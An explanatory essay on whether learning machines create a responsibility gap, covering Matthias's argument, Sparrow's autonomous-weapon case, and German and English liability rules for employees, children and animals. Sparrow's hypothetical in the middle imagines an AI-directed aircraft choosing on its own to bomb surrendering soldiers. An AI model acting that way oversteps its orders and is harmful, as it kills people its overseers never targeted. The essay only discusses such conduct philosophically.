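# Arguments that learning machines create no genuine responsibility gap

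## The case for a responsibility gap

A responsibility gap arises when a harm seems to call for holding someone responsible, but no person or machine meets the conditions for responsibility. The term comes from Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), an article about learning machines, which follow rules learned from data or experience rather than written by a programmer. Matthias argued that nobody controls or predicts such a machine well enough to be justly held responsible for the harm it does.

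Many philosophers and lawyers think Matthias was wrong. They reply that people have long answered for unpredictable agents, as parents do for small children, owners for dogs and employers for their staff. They think whoever oversees a learning machine can answer for it in the same way. To judge that reply, we need to know exactly what Matthias thought was missing, because "responsibility" has several meanings and his argument applies to some more than others.

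### What "responsible" can mean

In *Responsibility*, Neal Tognazzini (2013) illustrates the main meanings of responsibility with a party guest who knocks over an expensive vase. The guest is causally responsible for the broken vase because it fell when the guest bumped into it. A cat or a gust of wind could be responsible in this sense. Role responsibility consists of the duties that come with a position, such as a guest's duty to be careful around the host's belongings. The host is asking about moral responsibility when he or she angrily says, "Who's responsible for this?" The host can already see how the vase fell, and wants to know whose fault it was and perhaps who is going to pay.

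Even that question combines answerability, blameworthiness and liability. A person is answerable for an event if others can properly ask them to explain and justify what happened. The guest is answerable for the vase even if "I caught my foot on the rug" turns out to be a good answer. Blameworthiness is narrower, since it requires a fault of one's own that makes blame fitting. A guest who swept the vase off the table out of spite is blameworthy, but one who tripped on the rug is not. Liability is a legal duty to compensate or to undergo punishment, and either guest might have to pay the host.

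A person can be legally liable without being to blame. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) describes several kinds of legal responsibility. Most crimes require both an act and a guilty state of mind. Negligence, which the paper calls the "workhorse" among civil wrongs in common-law countries such as England and the United States, requires that the defendant owed the victim a duty of care and broke it, and that the breach caused a harm of the kind the duty was meant to prevent. But the law also has strict liability, which applies even if the person took all reasonable care, and vicarious liability, under which one party (usually an employer) is liable for a wrong that another party committed. A court applying a strict rule could make the guest who tripped pay for the vase without blaming the guest.

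Blame has more to do with feelings. In 1962 the philosopher P. F. Strawson described the "reactive attitudes", such as resentment, gratitude and guilt, by which people hold one another responsible. Tognazzini reports that, on the most common view today, a person is morally responsible when these attitudes towards them are appropriate. Matthias, working within this tradition, writes that to judge someone responsible is to think either that they should be able to explain their intentions and beliefs when asked, or that they rightly attract resentment, gratitude, censure or praise. He therefore uses "responsible" to cover both answerability and blameworthiness. He adds in a footnote that he will mostly treat moral and legal responsibility together, including liability. This makes his conclusion very broad, but it also leaves his argument open to objection, because a good reason not to blame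 a manufacturer need not be a good reason to excuse it from liability.

### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually recognise two conditions that a person must meet to deserve praise or blame for an action (*The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018). The control condition requires that the person had control over what happened. In practical terms, Porter and colleagues say, the person could have chosen not to bring it about. A guest who is shoved into a vase has no such choice. The knowledge condition requires that the person foresaw the outcome or should have foreseen it. A guest who sits on a cushion, with no reason to suspect that the host has hidden a vase underneath, fails this condition and has an excuse.

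An example from the encyclopedia shows why the words "should have foreseen" matter. John presses a button on the wall of a gym, thinking it is a light switch. The button starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing, and she falls and breaks her arm. John's ignorance seems to excuse him. But most philosophers think it does not excuse him if it is his own fault, for instance because he works there and threw away the instruction booklet unread, or because he ignored a sign above the button. Philosophers disagree about how precise the foresight has to be. Some hold that John needs to have thought of an injury of exactly this kind, while others hold that it is enough if he thought someone might get hurt.

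Matthias treats knowledge as part of control. On his account, an agent has the control that responsibility requires only if the agent knows the particular facts surrounding the action and can freely choose among suitable alternatives on the basis of those facts. Most philosophers treat knowledge and control as separate conditions, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* name several who make knowledge part of control. If it is, then someone on a runaway bus who foresees the crash but cannot stop it lacks control, and so does John, who could easily have kept his finger off the button but did not foresee the fall. Likewise, if a machine's makers cannot predict it, that alone means they do not control it.

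Matthias takes his notion of control from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes their book on the subject as the most influential of its kind. For Fischer and Ravizza, the control that matters is guidance, which means that the action comes from a process in the agent that is the agent's own and responds to reasons. The agent need not have been able to do something else. Their analysis starts from how people govern their own conduct, but Matthias needs it to extend to the conduct of a device that left the factory months ago.

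### The argument of 2004

Matthias does not number his premises. Laid out in order, they run roughly as follows.

1. It is just to hold a person responsible for something only if the person had control over it, which includes knowing the relevant facts.
2. Control over what a machine does normally lies with its operator, as long as the machine works as specified, and with its manufacturer or programmer when it does not.
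3. A machine that learns in use changes the rules by which it acts, and does so in response to surroundings that nobody can fully predict or control.
4. There is therefore a growing class of machine actions over which neither operator nor manufacturer has enough control.
5. It would be unjust to hold any of these people responsible for those actions.
6. Society cannot realistically give up such machines, because simpler programs cannot do the work.

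He concludes that society faces a responsibility gap, and that the traditional ways of assigning responsibility cannot bridge it.

This list omits the premise that the machine is not responsible either, because Matthias barely discusses it. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, states explicitly that autonomous machines will cause good and bad outcomes but cannot, or will not, bear moral or legal responsibility for them. Few of Matthias's critics would object. Porter and colleagues describe the premise as the consensus, and their own reason for it is that such systems do not act voluntarily, since they cannot choose not to do what they do.

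The second premise rests on Matthias's account of how responsibility passes from maker to user, in which the operating manual plays a surprisingly large part. A manual specifies what a device will do in normal operation and how it will react to the user's actions. With that information, the operator can handle the device predictably and as they decide. Control and responsibility then pass to the operator, who signals acceptance by switching the machine on and using it as the manual directs. If the machine then does something outside the specification, it has a flaw, and responsibility returns to the manufacturer.

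Common knowledge can serve as the manual, as it does for a candle. If a man burns down his house while using a candle in the ordinary way, Matthias says, he is fully responsible, because everybody knows that a candle's flame can set fire to things. The manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes, because no one expects a candle to explode and the user could not have allowed for it.

Learning in use disrupts this arrangement for both the manufacturer and the operator. The manufacturer cannot document everything the machine will do, because the machine will learn some of its behaviour later, in the customer's home or office. The operator therefore never receives the knowledge needed to control it. The operator also cannot pass responsibility back to the manufacturer in the usual way, because the machine has no flaw and adapted as it was supposed to. Matthias goes further, arguing that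 errors are part of the design, since a machine that learns by trial and error has to make them to find out what works. Its creator cannot remove them all beforehand and must permit them.

Matthias describes this loss of control as gradual, with each programming technique moving the programmer a little further from the product. A programmer who writes every instruction by hand can inspect and correct any of them, so the program's errors are the programmer's own. In an expert system, which draws conclusions from stored facts and rules, the programmer no longer dictates the order of the steps but can still read the rules. A neural network stores what it has learned as numerical weights, which people cannot interpret directly and can only probe by running test cases. With reinforcement learning, in which a system adjusts itself based on the results of its own trials, even those tests go out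 of date if the system keeps learning while in use. Matthias also includes programs that evolve other programs, and agents that move about where their makers cannot observe them. He calls the programmer who results from these changes a "creator of software organisms", whose lost control passes partly to the machine and partly to its surroundings.

Matthias thinks the obvious remedy, having a person watch the machine, is often impossible or pointless. Sometimes the machine has information that the human lacks, and sometimes it works too fast for a person to monitor, as with software that runs sixteen elevators in a ninety-floor tower. He adds that nobody would need the machines if an expert could stand beside each one.

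The outline of his argument is still mostly current. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies it to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, and finds that no user, developer or deployer has complete control over what the agents do. Porter and colleagues describe a slightly different difficulty, stressing that people build machine-learning systems without giving them complete instructions for reaching their goals, which makes the results uncertain whether or not the system keeps learning after release.

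### The robot pet

Matthias's clearest example involves AIBO, a small robot that Sony began selling in 1999 as an intelligent toy for children and a substitute for a pet in a city apartment. AIBO could learn to react to words such as "come here", and in Sony's experiments it learned new ways of walking when its built-in step worked poorly on deep Persian carpets. Some of those experiments used modified robots that were not on the market, and Matthias's example also requires a modified robot.

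He imagines an advanced version that can keep changing its walk to improve its overall performance. Through a little experimenting, it learns that its battery lasts longer when it gallops, because galloping reduces friction with the ground, so it starts galloping. One day, while running around the apartment, it collides with a small child and injures him.

Matthias asks who is responsible for the child's injury. It might be the manufacturer, though he asks why exactly, or the child's parents, because they put the robot into operation in their apartment. Or perhaps nobody can justly be called responsible, because the robot's ability to adapt made this development unforeseeable. His premises favour the last answer. The parents used the robot as the manual told them to, and the manual could not have mentioned galloping, because no robot had yet galloped when Sony printed it. The manufacturer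 built a robot that improves its own walk, which is what the customers paid for, and did not choose the gallop. Nobody appears to have been at fault.

Matthias does not say how heavy the robot is, whether Sony tested it around children, or whether the parents had seen it gallop before. One would want to know these details before excusing anyone, and much of the later dispute is about how to fill them in.

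In another of Matthias's cases, a vehicle on Mars learns from video images which kinds of ground are easy to cross, and then drives into a hole. The programmer can say that the method was sound and that the fatal decision rested on experience the vehicle gathered after landing. In another, an adaptive elevator leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs the company a lot of money. Matthias says the manufacturer could not have predicted this, but he concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such elevators without a proper warning. Some of his critics think this is the main point, though he calls it "a different point".

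The last case is a program that looks for lung cancer in microscope images, for use where no senior pathologist is available. Its designers have made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, but this produces more false alarms, which can harm patients financially and emotionally. This case fits the argument less well than the robot does, because the designers know about the false alarms and have deliberately accepted them as the lesser evil. Nobody can predict which patients will receive one, but the harm is expected, and Matthias himself remarks that here society as a whole decides to use a risky technology because it expects the benefits to be greater.

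### Blameless accidents and statistical forecasts

Matthias accepts that some harms are nobody's responsibility. Before he introduces any learning machine, he describes a NASA technician steering a vehicle on Mars by remote control. The technician can hardly see in a sandstorm, a radio signal takes twenty minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Matthias says that nobody would hold the technician responsible, and that nobody else is responsible either. When an accident is no one's fault, society assigns no responsibility and spreads the cost among its members through taxes and insurance.

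He is surely right about this, but it creates a problem for his argument. If people can accept the loss of a Mars vehicle as nobody's fault, they might also accept the harm done by the galloping robot as bad luck that insurance should cover. No one would then be responsible, but there would be no gap, because nothing would call for a responsible person. Matthias replies that with learning machines the traditional ways of assigning responsibility no longer agree with "our sense of justice". He does not say what distinguishes these harms from ordinary misfortunes, except that they will become increasingly common.

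The other point, made in a footnote, concerns prediction. A manufacturer may know very well how its elevators perform overall without being able to predict what a particular elevator will do on a particular afternoon. Matthias dismisses this. He argues that if 97 per cent of elevators run within one per cent of their best performance, that does not guarantee that a given elevator will make no mistake, and so does not usefully answer the question of responsibility. He gives this claim only one sentence, though much depends on it, because if knowing the failure rate were enough for the knowledge condition, many manufacturers of learning machines would meet it.

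### Sparrow and the autonomous weapon

Three years later the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, reached a similar conclusion by going through the candidates for responsibility one at a time. He imagines an aircraft, directed by a sophisticated artificial intelligence, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The machine made no targeting error, and its orders were clear. It knew the situation and had reasons for what it did, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, and Sparrow asks who should be tried when a machine does it.

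The programmers are responsible if they were negligent, but they may not have been. If they told the army that the system could attack the wrong targets, whoever sent it into battle took on that risk. More important for Sparrow, an autonomous system can by its nature make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged, especially if it learns from experience. Holding them responsible for those choices would be like holding parents responsible for what their children do after leaving home.

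Armies prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible for what an autonomous weapon does. An officer who orders long-range artillery to fire accepts that some shells will land in the wrong place, and is responsible when they do. Sparrow concedes that this comparison may hold if "autonomous" only means that the weapon is sometimes unpredictable, but he thinks it means more than that. If a weapon really chooses its own targets, he argues, at some point it becomes unfair to hold the officer responsible for its choices.

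Sparrow also argues against holding the machine itself responsible. To hold someone morally responsible, he says, is to regard them as a proper object of praise or blame, and so of reward or punishment, and punishment has to make its object suffer. Docking a machine's wages, locking it up or destroying it would therefore be punishment only if the machine suffered in a way that could move other people, so that they would feel they had wronged it if it turned out to be innocent. A machine like that would be a moral person, and its destruction in battle would matter as much as a soldier's death, which would defeat the purpose of sending machines to fight. Sparrow doubts that such machines will ever exist. He thinks that for the foreseeable future autonomous weapons will be like child soldiers, who act too independently for others to be responsible for what they do but are not developed enough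 to be responsible themselves.

Matthias and Sparrow describe much the same gap but draw opposite practical conclusions from it. Matthias thinks society cannot do without learning machines and must find a way to live with the gap. Sparrow thinks a just war requires that someone can bear responsibility for each death in it, and concludes that it would be wrong to deploy autonomous weapons. Their arguments also differ. Matthias's depends on unpredictability, while Sparrow comes close to granting that unpredictability alone would leave the commander responsible. Sparrow thinks the commander is not responsible because the machine makes a choice of its own, though he admits that the sense in which it "could" choose otherwise must remain "somewhat mysterious". A critic who doubts that machines make choices in any such sense can accept everything Sparrow says about artillery and still hold the commander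 responsible.

Sparrow, unlike Matthias, distinguishes isolated accidents from a regular absence of responsibility. He agrees that in war it will be very hard to determine who was responsible for some deaths, and that perhaps nobody was responsible for some of them. He treats these as regrettable failures in individual cases, but thinks it is a different matter if the nature of a weapon makes it typically impossible to hold anyone responsible for the people it kills. Applied to the robot pet, this distinction would mean that one freak collision is bad luck, but that it is a problem of justice if a whole kind of product regularly causes injuries for which nobody is responsible. Sparrow draws the distinction only for weapons and defends it by appeal to the respect that armies owe their enemies, so it needs a new defence to cover toys and elevators.

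### Unknown culprits and many hands

Two other problems are often also called responsibility gaps. One is a lack of evidence. Suppose the host comes back from the kitchen to find the vase in pieces and the room empty. Somebody may well be to blame, but the host does not know who. A camera in the room would have supplied the missing evidence. If Matthias is right, a camera would not help with the robot pet, because even a complete record of what happened would show nobody who met the conditions for responsibility.

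The problem of many hands arises when many people contribute to an outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) treats it as a difficulty in determining who was responsible for what, and illustrates it with the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. Investigators found software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface, exaggerated claims of reliability and a poor response to early accident reports, but they found it hard to blame any one person. Yet many of those involved could have acted differently, and according to the entry, the difficulty does not mean there was no moral responsibility.

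The philosopher Ibo van de Poel and his co-authors use the phrase more strictly, for cases in which it is reasonable to hold a group morally responsible for an outcome but not reasonable to hold any individual member responsible, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*. For example, twenty guests might each lean lightly on the same table until it tips and a vase slides off, though none of them leaned hard enough to be at fault. This is closer to Matthias's gap because no individual is to blame, but the group can still be held responsible. In Matthias's cases, nobody could be held responsible even if one person had designed, built and sold the robot alone.

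Real accidents with learning machines will often involve all of these problems at once, which makes them easy to confuse. *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, for example, traces responsibility gaps to a lack of control and says that this makes it hard to blame one individual. That would leave open whether several individuals, or the company they work for, deserve the blame together. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, say that bureaucracies and corporations were producing gaps in blame long before machine learning. If they are right, learning machines have made an old problem worse and more visible, and it is fair to ask how people handled it before.

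Later authors have split the gap into several kinds. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility (people's readiness to prevent harm), and they class Matthias's as a gap in culpability. Danaher reports a European Commission study that counts five gaps, including a separate one in compensation. His own earlier work describes a gap in retribution.

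## Parents, animal owners and employers as precedents

Long before learning machines existed, people had to deal with harm that nobody controlled. In *Learning robots and human responsibility*, Marino and Tamburrini (2006) think that the legal rules developed for such harm can also cover robots. Their short article is an early version of the precedent argument, which compares the makers and operators of learning machines to parents, owners, employers and other overseers. An overseer is a person or body that is in charge of an agent not fully responsible for itself, or that an agent acts on behalf of.

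### Responsibility without control

Marino and Tamburrini agree with Matthias that makers often cannot predict what a learning robot will do, and they add further reasons. Some come from the theory of "probably approximately correct" learning, which studies when a program can learn a rule from randomly chosen examples with any desired accuracy and probability of success. A manufacturer cannot always rely on such results to certify a robot, because some fairly simple classes of rules provably cannot be learned in this way. The theory also makes assumptions that are often unrealistic, such as that every training example is correctly labelled. Even if a manufacturer can guarantee that errors will be rare, it may not know how bad they will be.

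Ordinary testing has a similar weakness. A system can do well on its training and test examples but badly on new ones, because it fits the examples it was given too closely. Marino and Tamburrini cite an experiment in which this problem made one learning method 10 to 25 per cent less accurate on most tasks.

Marino and Tamburrini disagree with Matthias's first premise, that responsibility requires control. They accept that philosophers commonly rely on this "control requirement" when discussing moral responsibility, but they think Matthias stretches it too far by applying it to every situation in which justice calls for someone to be responsible. Courts regularly hold someone responsible for damage even when nobody can clearly trace its causes and nobody is clearly to blame. They do so using concepts as traditional as those Matthias has in mind.

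Marino and Tamburrini give the examples of parents and tutors, pet owners, factory owners whose workers cause damage, and producers of goods. Parents who fail to educate, care for or watch their children properly are sometimes responsible for the damage the children do, even if no clear causal chain connects the parents to it. For producers, whose connection to the harm is looser still, they appeal to the maxim *ubi commoda ibi incommoda*, meaning that whoever takes the benefits must also take the burdens. A producer who expects to profit from a product must therefore bear the cost of the harm it does to workers, consumers and society at large.

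On their account, to solve such a case society has to identify what damage might occur, decide how much of it is tolerable, and settle how to share the compensation, rather than start by looking for the person who was in control. Lawmakers could follow the same steps for learning robots.

This reply is stronger because Matthias himself appeals to "our sense of justice". If he means what people generally find just, then how people have long treated similar cases is evidence against him. Suppose a dog that has never bitten anyone bites a visitor. The owner may have had no warning and no chance to stop it, but most people would still expect the owner to pay the doctor's bill. A defender of Matthias could rightly reply that an old practice can be unjust, and point out that Roman law had detailed rules about what masters owed on their slaves' business dealings. But the defender would still have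 to explain what is unjust about making the dog's owner pay.

Santoro, Marino and Tamburrini (2008), in *Learning robots interacting with humans*, trace the unpredictability of learning robots to the background assumptions that any learning program needs, which are conjectures and may be false. They again reject the control requirement. In *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*, the philosopher Deborah Johnson (2014) quotes their remark that there are "a variety of conceptual frameworks and technical tools" for assigning responsibility without requiring control, and gives strict liability as an obvious example.

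### Engineers and employers

Nagenborg, Capurro and colleagues (2008), in *Ethical Regulations on Robotics in Europe*, argue from the professional codes of engineers and computer scientists. The code of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which then had 370,000 members, commits them to accepting responsibility for making decisions consistent with public safety, health and welfare. The code of the Association for Computing Machinery likewise requires computing professionals to try to avoid harmful effects on health and welfare. Nagenborg and colleagues argue that letting developers and producers disown a robot because it was too complex would seriously break with how these professions see themselves. They consider it unacceptable in principle to free developers and producers of all responsibility for a machine's misbehaviour. In Johnson's summary, such responsibility "comes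 with the territory" of being an engineer.

The codes describe a role responsibility, but they do not by themselves show that a careful engineer is to blame when a robot causes harm. An engineer can promise to try to avoid harm, keep the promise, and still build a robot that hurts someone. The codes are better evidence of answerability, because an engineer who has accepted responsibility for public safety can hardly refuse to explain why the robot started galloping.

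Nagenborg and colleagues also propose that when a learning robot causes damage, its keeper should have to prove their innocence, for example by showing that they followed the operating instructions. The producer would then be responsible, even if the robot had no flaw. Matthias thought that neither user nor maker was responsible when the user had followed the manual and the robot had no flaw. Nagenborg and colleagues also suggest fitting robots with a "black box" that experts could examine after an accident.

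The philosopher Peter Asaro has looked for precedents in several areas of law, including product liability, vicarious liability and the law of agency. The law of agency, which applies when one person authorises another to act on their behalf, would make whoever authorised a robot responsible for what it did for them. Asaro warned in 2007 that this might burden owners too heavily and protect manufacturers who had designed their robots badly.

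Asaro (2016), in *The Liability Problem for Autonomous Artificial Agents*, is more doubtful that existing rules will be enough. He thinks the law could deal with unpredictability alone by holding liable whoever introduced it. The difficulty is that a learning machine also acts on its own without being a legal agent. If someone uses a hammer as a weapon, the victim can sue that person, but a machine that acts independently may have no user to sue.

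Asaro also points out that the precedents have limits. Parents may be liable for what their small children do, but usually not for what their adult children do, because adults have learned enough to be legal agents themselves. An employer usually pays if a driver hits a parked car while making deliveries. But if the driver has taken the truck to visit a friend, which lawyers call a "frolic", the driver is liable instead of the employer.

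In both of Asaro's examples, the overseer stops being liable when somebody else can be held responsible instead. This weakens Sparrow's comparison between the programmers of an autonomous weapon and parents whose children have left home. Blaming those parents would be unfair largely because their grown children can be held responsible for their own actions. Since Sparrow's weapon can't be held responsible, the comparison gives no clear reason to excuse its programmers. A small child would be a closer match, and parents are sometimes held responsible for what their small children do.

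### Employees, children and animals in German law

The liability rules for parents, animal owners and employers differ in who has to pay and why, which a list of precedents can obscure. Some of them excuse an overseer who took proper care. The German Civil Code makes the rules easy to compare because it deals with employees, children and animals in three consecutive sections.

Section 831 covers people who use others to carry out tasks, such as employers. If a worker unlawfully injures someone while doing the job, the law presumes that the employer was careless. According to Bezzenberger's outline, *§ 831 I BGB Schadensersatz-Haftung für Verrichtungsgehilfen* (2005), this means careless in choosing, equipping or supervising the worker. The employer can escape liability by proving that there was no such carelessness or that it made no difference. As Rüfner explains in *Gesetzliche Schuldverhältnisse*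 (2012), the worker's act has to be unlawful, but the worker does not have to be at fault. This would make the rule easier to apply to robots, which can hardly be at fault.

A German employer therefore answers for his or her own presumed fault. In common-law countries, by contrast, vicarious liability applies however carefully the employer chose and supervised the worker. A 1956 German case, summarised in the University of Texas School of Law's *Tort Law*, shows how much can depend on supervision. Someone slipped on a snowy path beside a house. The owner had passed the duty of sanding the path to the ground-floor tenants, in this case a 76-year-old widow, and the manager who might have checked on her had three blocks to look after. The court found the supervision inadequate and held the owner liable.

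Section 832 applies to anyone with a legal duty to supervise a minor, or an adult who needs supervision because of a mental or physical condition. In the English text published by LawEuro (2021), the supervisor must compensate third parties for damage that the person unlawfully causes, unless the supervisor shows that he or she supervised properly or that the damage would have happened anyway. Someone who takes on the supervision by contract, such as a paid childminder, has the same responsibility. An exercise from the Universität Würzburg concerns whether parents breach their duty by letting a seven-year-old cycle in traffic alone. Parents who gave a child only reasonable freedom would owe nothing, even if the child did a lot of damage.

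The rule for pets is much stricter. Under section 833, the keeper of an animal must pay if it kills or injures a person or damages property, and the keeper of a pet cannot avoid this liability by proving that they took care. Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) applied this rule to a cat in *Voraussetzungen der Tierhalterhaftung* (2022). The claimant said the cat bit his hand when he reached under a sofa bed to push it together. He needed six operations. The owner's insurer replied that cats do not normally bite and that the claimant must have provoked this one. The lower courts rejected his claim because he could not prove exactly how the bite had happened.

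The BGH overturned that decision and sent the case back. It held that the conditions for liability were met if the defendant's cat had bitten the claimant, whether the cat had been under the sofa or under the table. Such details could matter only if the claimant's own conduct gave a reason to reduce or exclude his claim. Under the court's test, the keeper is liable when "unpredictable and independent" behaviour that belongs to the animal's nature helps to cause the injury.

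The test that Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) uses for animal keepers' liability strongly supports the precedent argument. Matthias thinks it is unjust to hold people responsible for a machine when it is unpredictable and acts independently, but the BGH holds keepers liable for their animals because animals have those same two features.

Von Danwitz (2016), in *Ungeklärte Fragen im Rahmen des § 833 BGB*, gives three reasons for holding animal keepers strictly liable. Keeping a dangerous animal is acceptable only if other people are sure of compensation. Nobody should have to accept an injury from a frightened elephant as an ordinary risk of life. Strict liability also encourages keepers to be more careful. These reasons would apply even if the keeper had done nothing wrong.

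Section 833 applies only if the danger comes from the animal's own behaviour. Einfall im Recht's *Die Lösungsskizze zum Podcast*, a model answer for law students, explains that the section does not apply if someone uses an animal merely as a "mechanical tool", or if the animal only follows a person's will. Human conduct then causes the harm, and the ordinary rules apply. A factory robot that repeats a fixed movement resembles such a tool, whereas the galloping robot pet is more like the cat.

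Keepers of working animals face a less strict rule. If the animal serves the keeper's profession, business or livelihood, the keeper is not liable after proving proper supervision, or that the harm would have happened anyway. German lawmakers added this exception in 1908. According to the German accident insurance association DGUV, the BGH later acknowledged that conditions had changed, partly because insurance against such risks is now common. But the court upheld the exception, reasoning that keepers of working animals depend on them for professional or economic reasons.

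This exception fits poorly with the maxim that whoever takes the benefits must take the burdens, because a farmer who makes money from a guard dog has a defence that a pet owner lacks. Marino and Tamburrini may still be right that profit is a good reason to make someone pay, but German animal law does not consistently follow that principle.

### The English rules on animals

The *Animals Act 1971*, which applies in England and Wales, divides animals differently, into dangerous species and all others. A species is dangerous if it is not commonly domesticated in the British Islands and either its adults are likely to cause severe damage unless restrained or any damage they cause is likely to be severe. The keeper of a tiger is therefore liable for the damage it does, even if the cage was secure. An Oxford University Press textbook chapter adds that the keeper can be liable even if the animal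 never escaped the keeper's control.

For a dog, horse or other animal that is not of a dangerous species, the victim has to show three things. The damage must be of a kind that the animal was likely to cause unless restrained, or that was likely to be severe if the animal did cause it. That likelihood must come from characteristics that animals of its species do not normally have, or have only at particular times or in particular circumstances. The keeper must also have known about those characteristics. The keeper is not liable if, for instance, the damage was wholly the victim's own fault or the victim voluntarily accepted the risk.

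A careful keeper can still be liable, as the Court of Appeal's *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2001) shows. Some horses escaped from their field and one collided with a car. The trial judge found that the fence was adequate for "these normally docile horses" and that some unknown event had panicked them. The keepers had not been negligent, but they were liable because they knew that horses behave dangerously when they panic, even though they did not know what would frighten the horses that night, or when.

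| Rule | Who answers | Does proof of care excuse them? | Ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| German section 831: employees | Employer | Yes | Presumed carelessness in choosing, equipping or supervising the worker |
| German section 832: minors and others who need supervision | Parent or other supervisor | Yes | Presumed failure to supervise |
| German section 833: pets | Keeper | No | Exposing others to an unpredictable animal |
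| German section 833: working animals | Keeper | Yes | Presumed failure to supervise |
| English Act: dangerous species | Keeper | No | Keeping a kind of animal likely to do severe damage |
| English Act: other animals | Keeper | No, but the keeper must have known about the dangerous characteristics | Keeping an animal known to be dangerous, at least in some circumstances |

The English Act also prevents a gap when an animal is lost or abandoned, because the last keeper remains its keeper until somebody else becomes one. In Germany, by contrast, people who release animals into the wild are liable for them only until the animals are truly free-living, according to the Lifescape Project's *Rewilding in Germany*. If the English rule were applied to software that its makers cannot recall or observe, there would still be someone to sue, though that person might no longer have any control over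 the software.

### Treating robots as animals

In *Robots as Animals* (2009), Schaerer, Kelley and Nicolescu set out a framework for applying animal law to robots, which they developed with Gomez in *Liability in robotics* (2010). Asaro considers a version in which the law classes some advanced systems as wild animals and others as domesticated ones. Whoever kept a "wild" machine would be strictly liable for any damage it did. A "domesticated" machine would fall under the ordinary rules for property, because people do not expect it to hurt anyone in normal circumstances.

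In the 2010 article, the important distinction is between dangerous robots and safe ones. Kelley and his co-authors compare dangerous robots to dangerous dogs, which some countries restrict or ban, and suggest that similar measures might be appropriate. This goes beyond deciding who pays after an accident, since a ban keeps the machine out of people's homes.

Classifying machines in this way is attractive because it would make responsibility clear. A zoo knows it is responsible for a tiger even if it cannot predict what the tiger will do on a particular day. If the law classed a model of robot as dangerous, its keeper would know before switching it on that they were responsible for it, and nobody would have to reconstruct how the robot had learned the behaviour that hurt someone.

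Asaro doubts that the classification would be reliable, and asks how anyone could establish that an advanced robot is properly domesticated and will stay that way. Unlike a tiger or a house cat, a machine that keeps learning could move from one category to the other after its owner has bought it, and the owner might not know how far it could change. English law's rule for ordinary animals is a partial answer, since it makes the keeper of an unusually dangerous dog liable if he or she knows about the danger. A similar rule would help people harmed after the robot's new behaviour had come to light, but not the first victim.

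Asaro also worries that people facing large and uncertain liabilities might decide not to make or use beneficial machines, or might go out of business. Strict liability might then work only in profitable areas such as financial trading and self-driving cars, where large companies could absorb the risk. Kelley and his co-authors could reply that a rule for dangerous robots need not apply to safe ones, but this again depends on telling the two apart. There is also dispute over whether robots are enough like animals for any of these rules to fit.

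### The robot pet under each rule

None of these rules mentions robots, so they could apply to Matthias's robot pet only by analogy. In his example the robot injures its owners' child, so the parents would be responsible for both the robot and the victim. The rules are easier to compare if the injured child is instead a neighbour's son who has come to play.

The German rule for employees would probably not make the parents liable. Suppose the robot pet's job was to entertain the children. A court would presume that the parents had chosen or supervised it badly, but they could answer that they had bought it from a respected manufacturer and used it as the manual directed, and that it had never galloped before. At common law, an employer can be vicariously liable despite having been careful, but only if the worker did wrong, and it is not clear that a robot can do wrong. It is also unclear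 when a robot would be acting outside the scope of its employment.

Under the German rule for children, the parents' liability would depend on what they knew and how closely they watched the robot. If it had been walking quietly for months and started to gallop that afternoon, they would have a good defence. If it had been knocking over chairs all week, they would find it hard to justify leaving it in a room with a small child. The parents in Matthias's story may seem blameless partly because he does not mention whether there was any warning.

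The outcome is quite different under the rule for pets. The robot changed its own walk, started running without anyone telling it to, and hit the boy. A court that applied the BGH's test for the cat to the robot would find this behaviour unpredictable and independent, and order the parents to pay. The parents could not defend themselves by showing that the manual did not mention galloping. The boy's family would not have to explain how the robot had learned to gallop or prove exactly how it had hit him.

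Under the English rules, liability would depend on how dangerous the robot was and what the parents knew. A small toy is unlikely to count as belonging to a dangerous species, so the boy's family would have to show that the parents knew about its unusual gallop. If it had never galloped before, his family would probably lose. Like the keepers in *Mirvahedy*, however, the parents might be liable if they knew that robots of this model sometimes changed their walk in dangerous ways. If the robot belonged to the parents' twelve-year-old, who had seen it gallop but told no one, the *Animals Act 1971* would count the child's knowledge against the head of the household.

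The manufacturer might be liable as well, or instead. Under the proposal by Nagenborg and his co-authors, the manufacturer would be responsible and the parents would not, because they had followed the instructions. Marino and Tamburrini's maxim would lead to the same result, because the manufacturer profits from selling robots that learn. Ordinary product liability would not clearly do so, because European law at the time made producers strictly liable for *defective* products, and on Matthias's account the robot had no defect. The victim would have to argue that a toy that can teach itself to run into children is defective even if its learning program works well.

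Under existing rules applied by analogy, somebody could well have to pay for harm done by Matthias's robot pet. His other examples, an elevator, a Mars vehicle and a cancer-screening program, are harder for the precedent argument because they are working machines. If German courts treated them like working animals, their keepers could escape liability by proving that they had taken proper care. Many learning machines serve somebody's business or profession, so the strictest German animal rule would not cover them. To ensure that someone pays for the harm they do, lawmakers would have to extend that rule to working machines or make the producers liable.

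### What Marino and Tamburrini concede

Marino and Tamburrini conclude that there are no responsibility gaps in dealing with learning robots, but they reach this conclusion through a "shift from moral responsibility to another" concept, liability. They describe the gap as concerning only moral responsibility, and they do not try to show that anyone is morally responsible for harm that nobody controlled. They also admit that adapting the old rules to robots will be difficult, and that robots must be a very special kind of machine if people compare them with children and pets.

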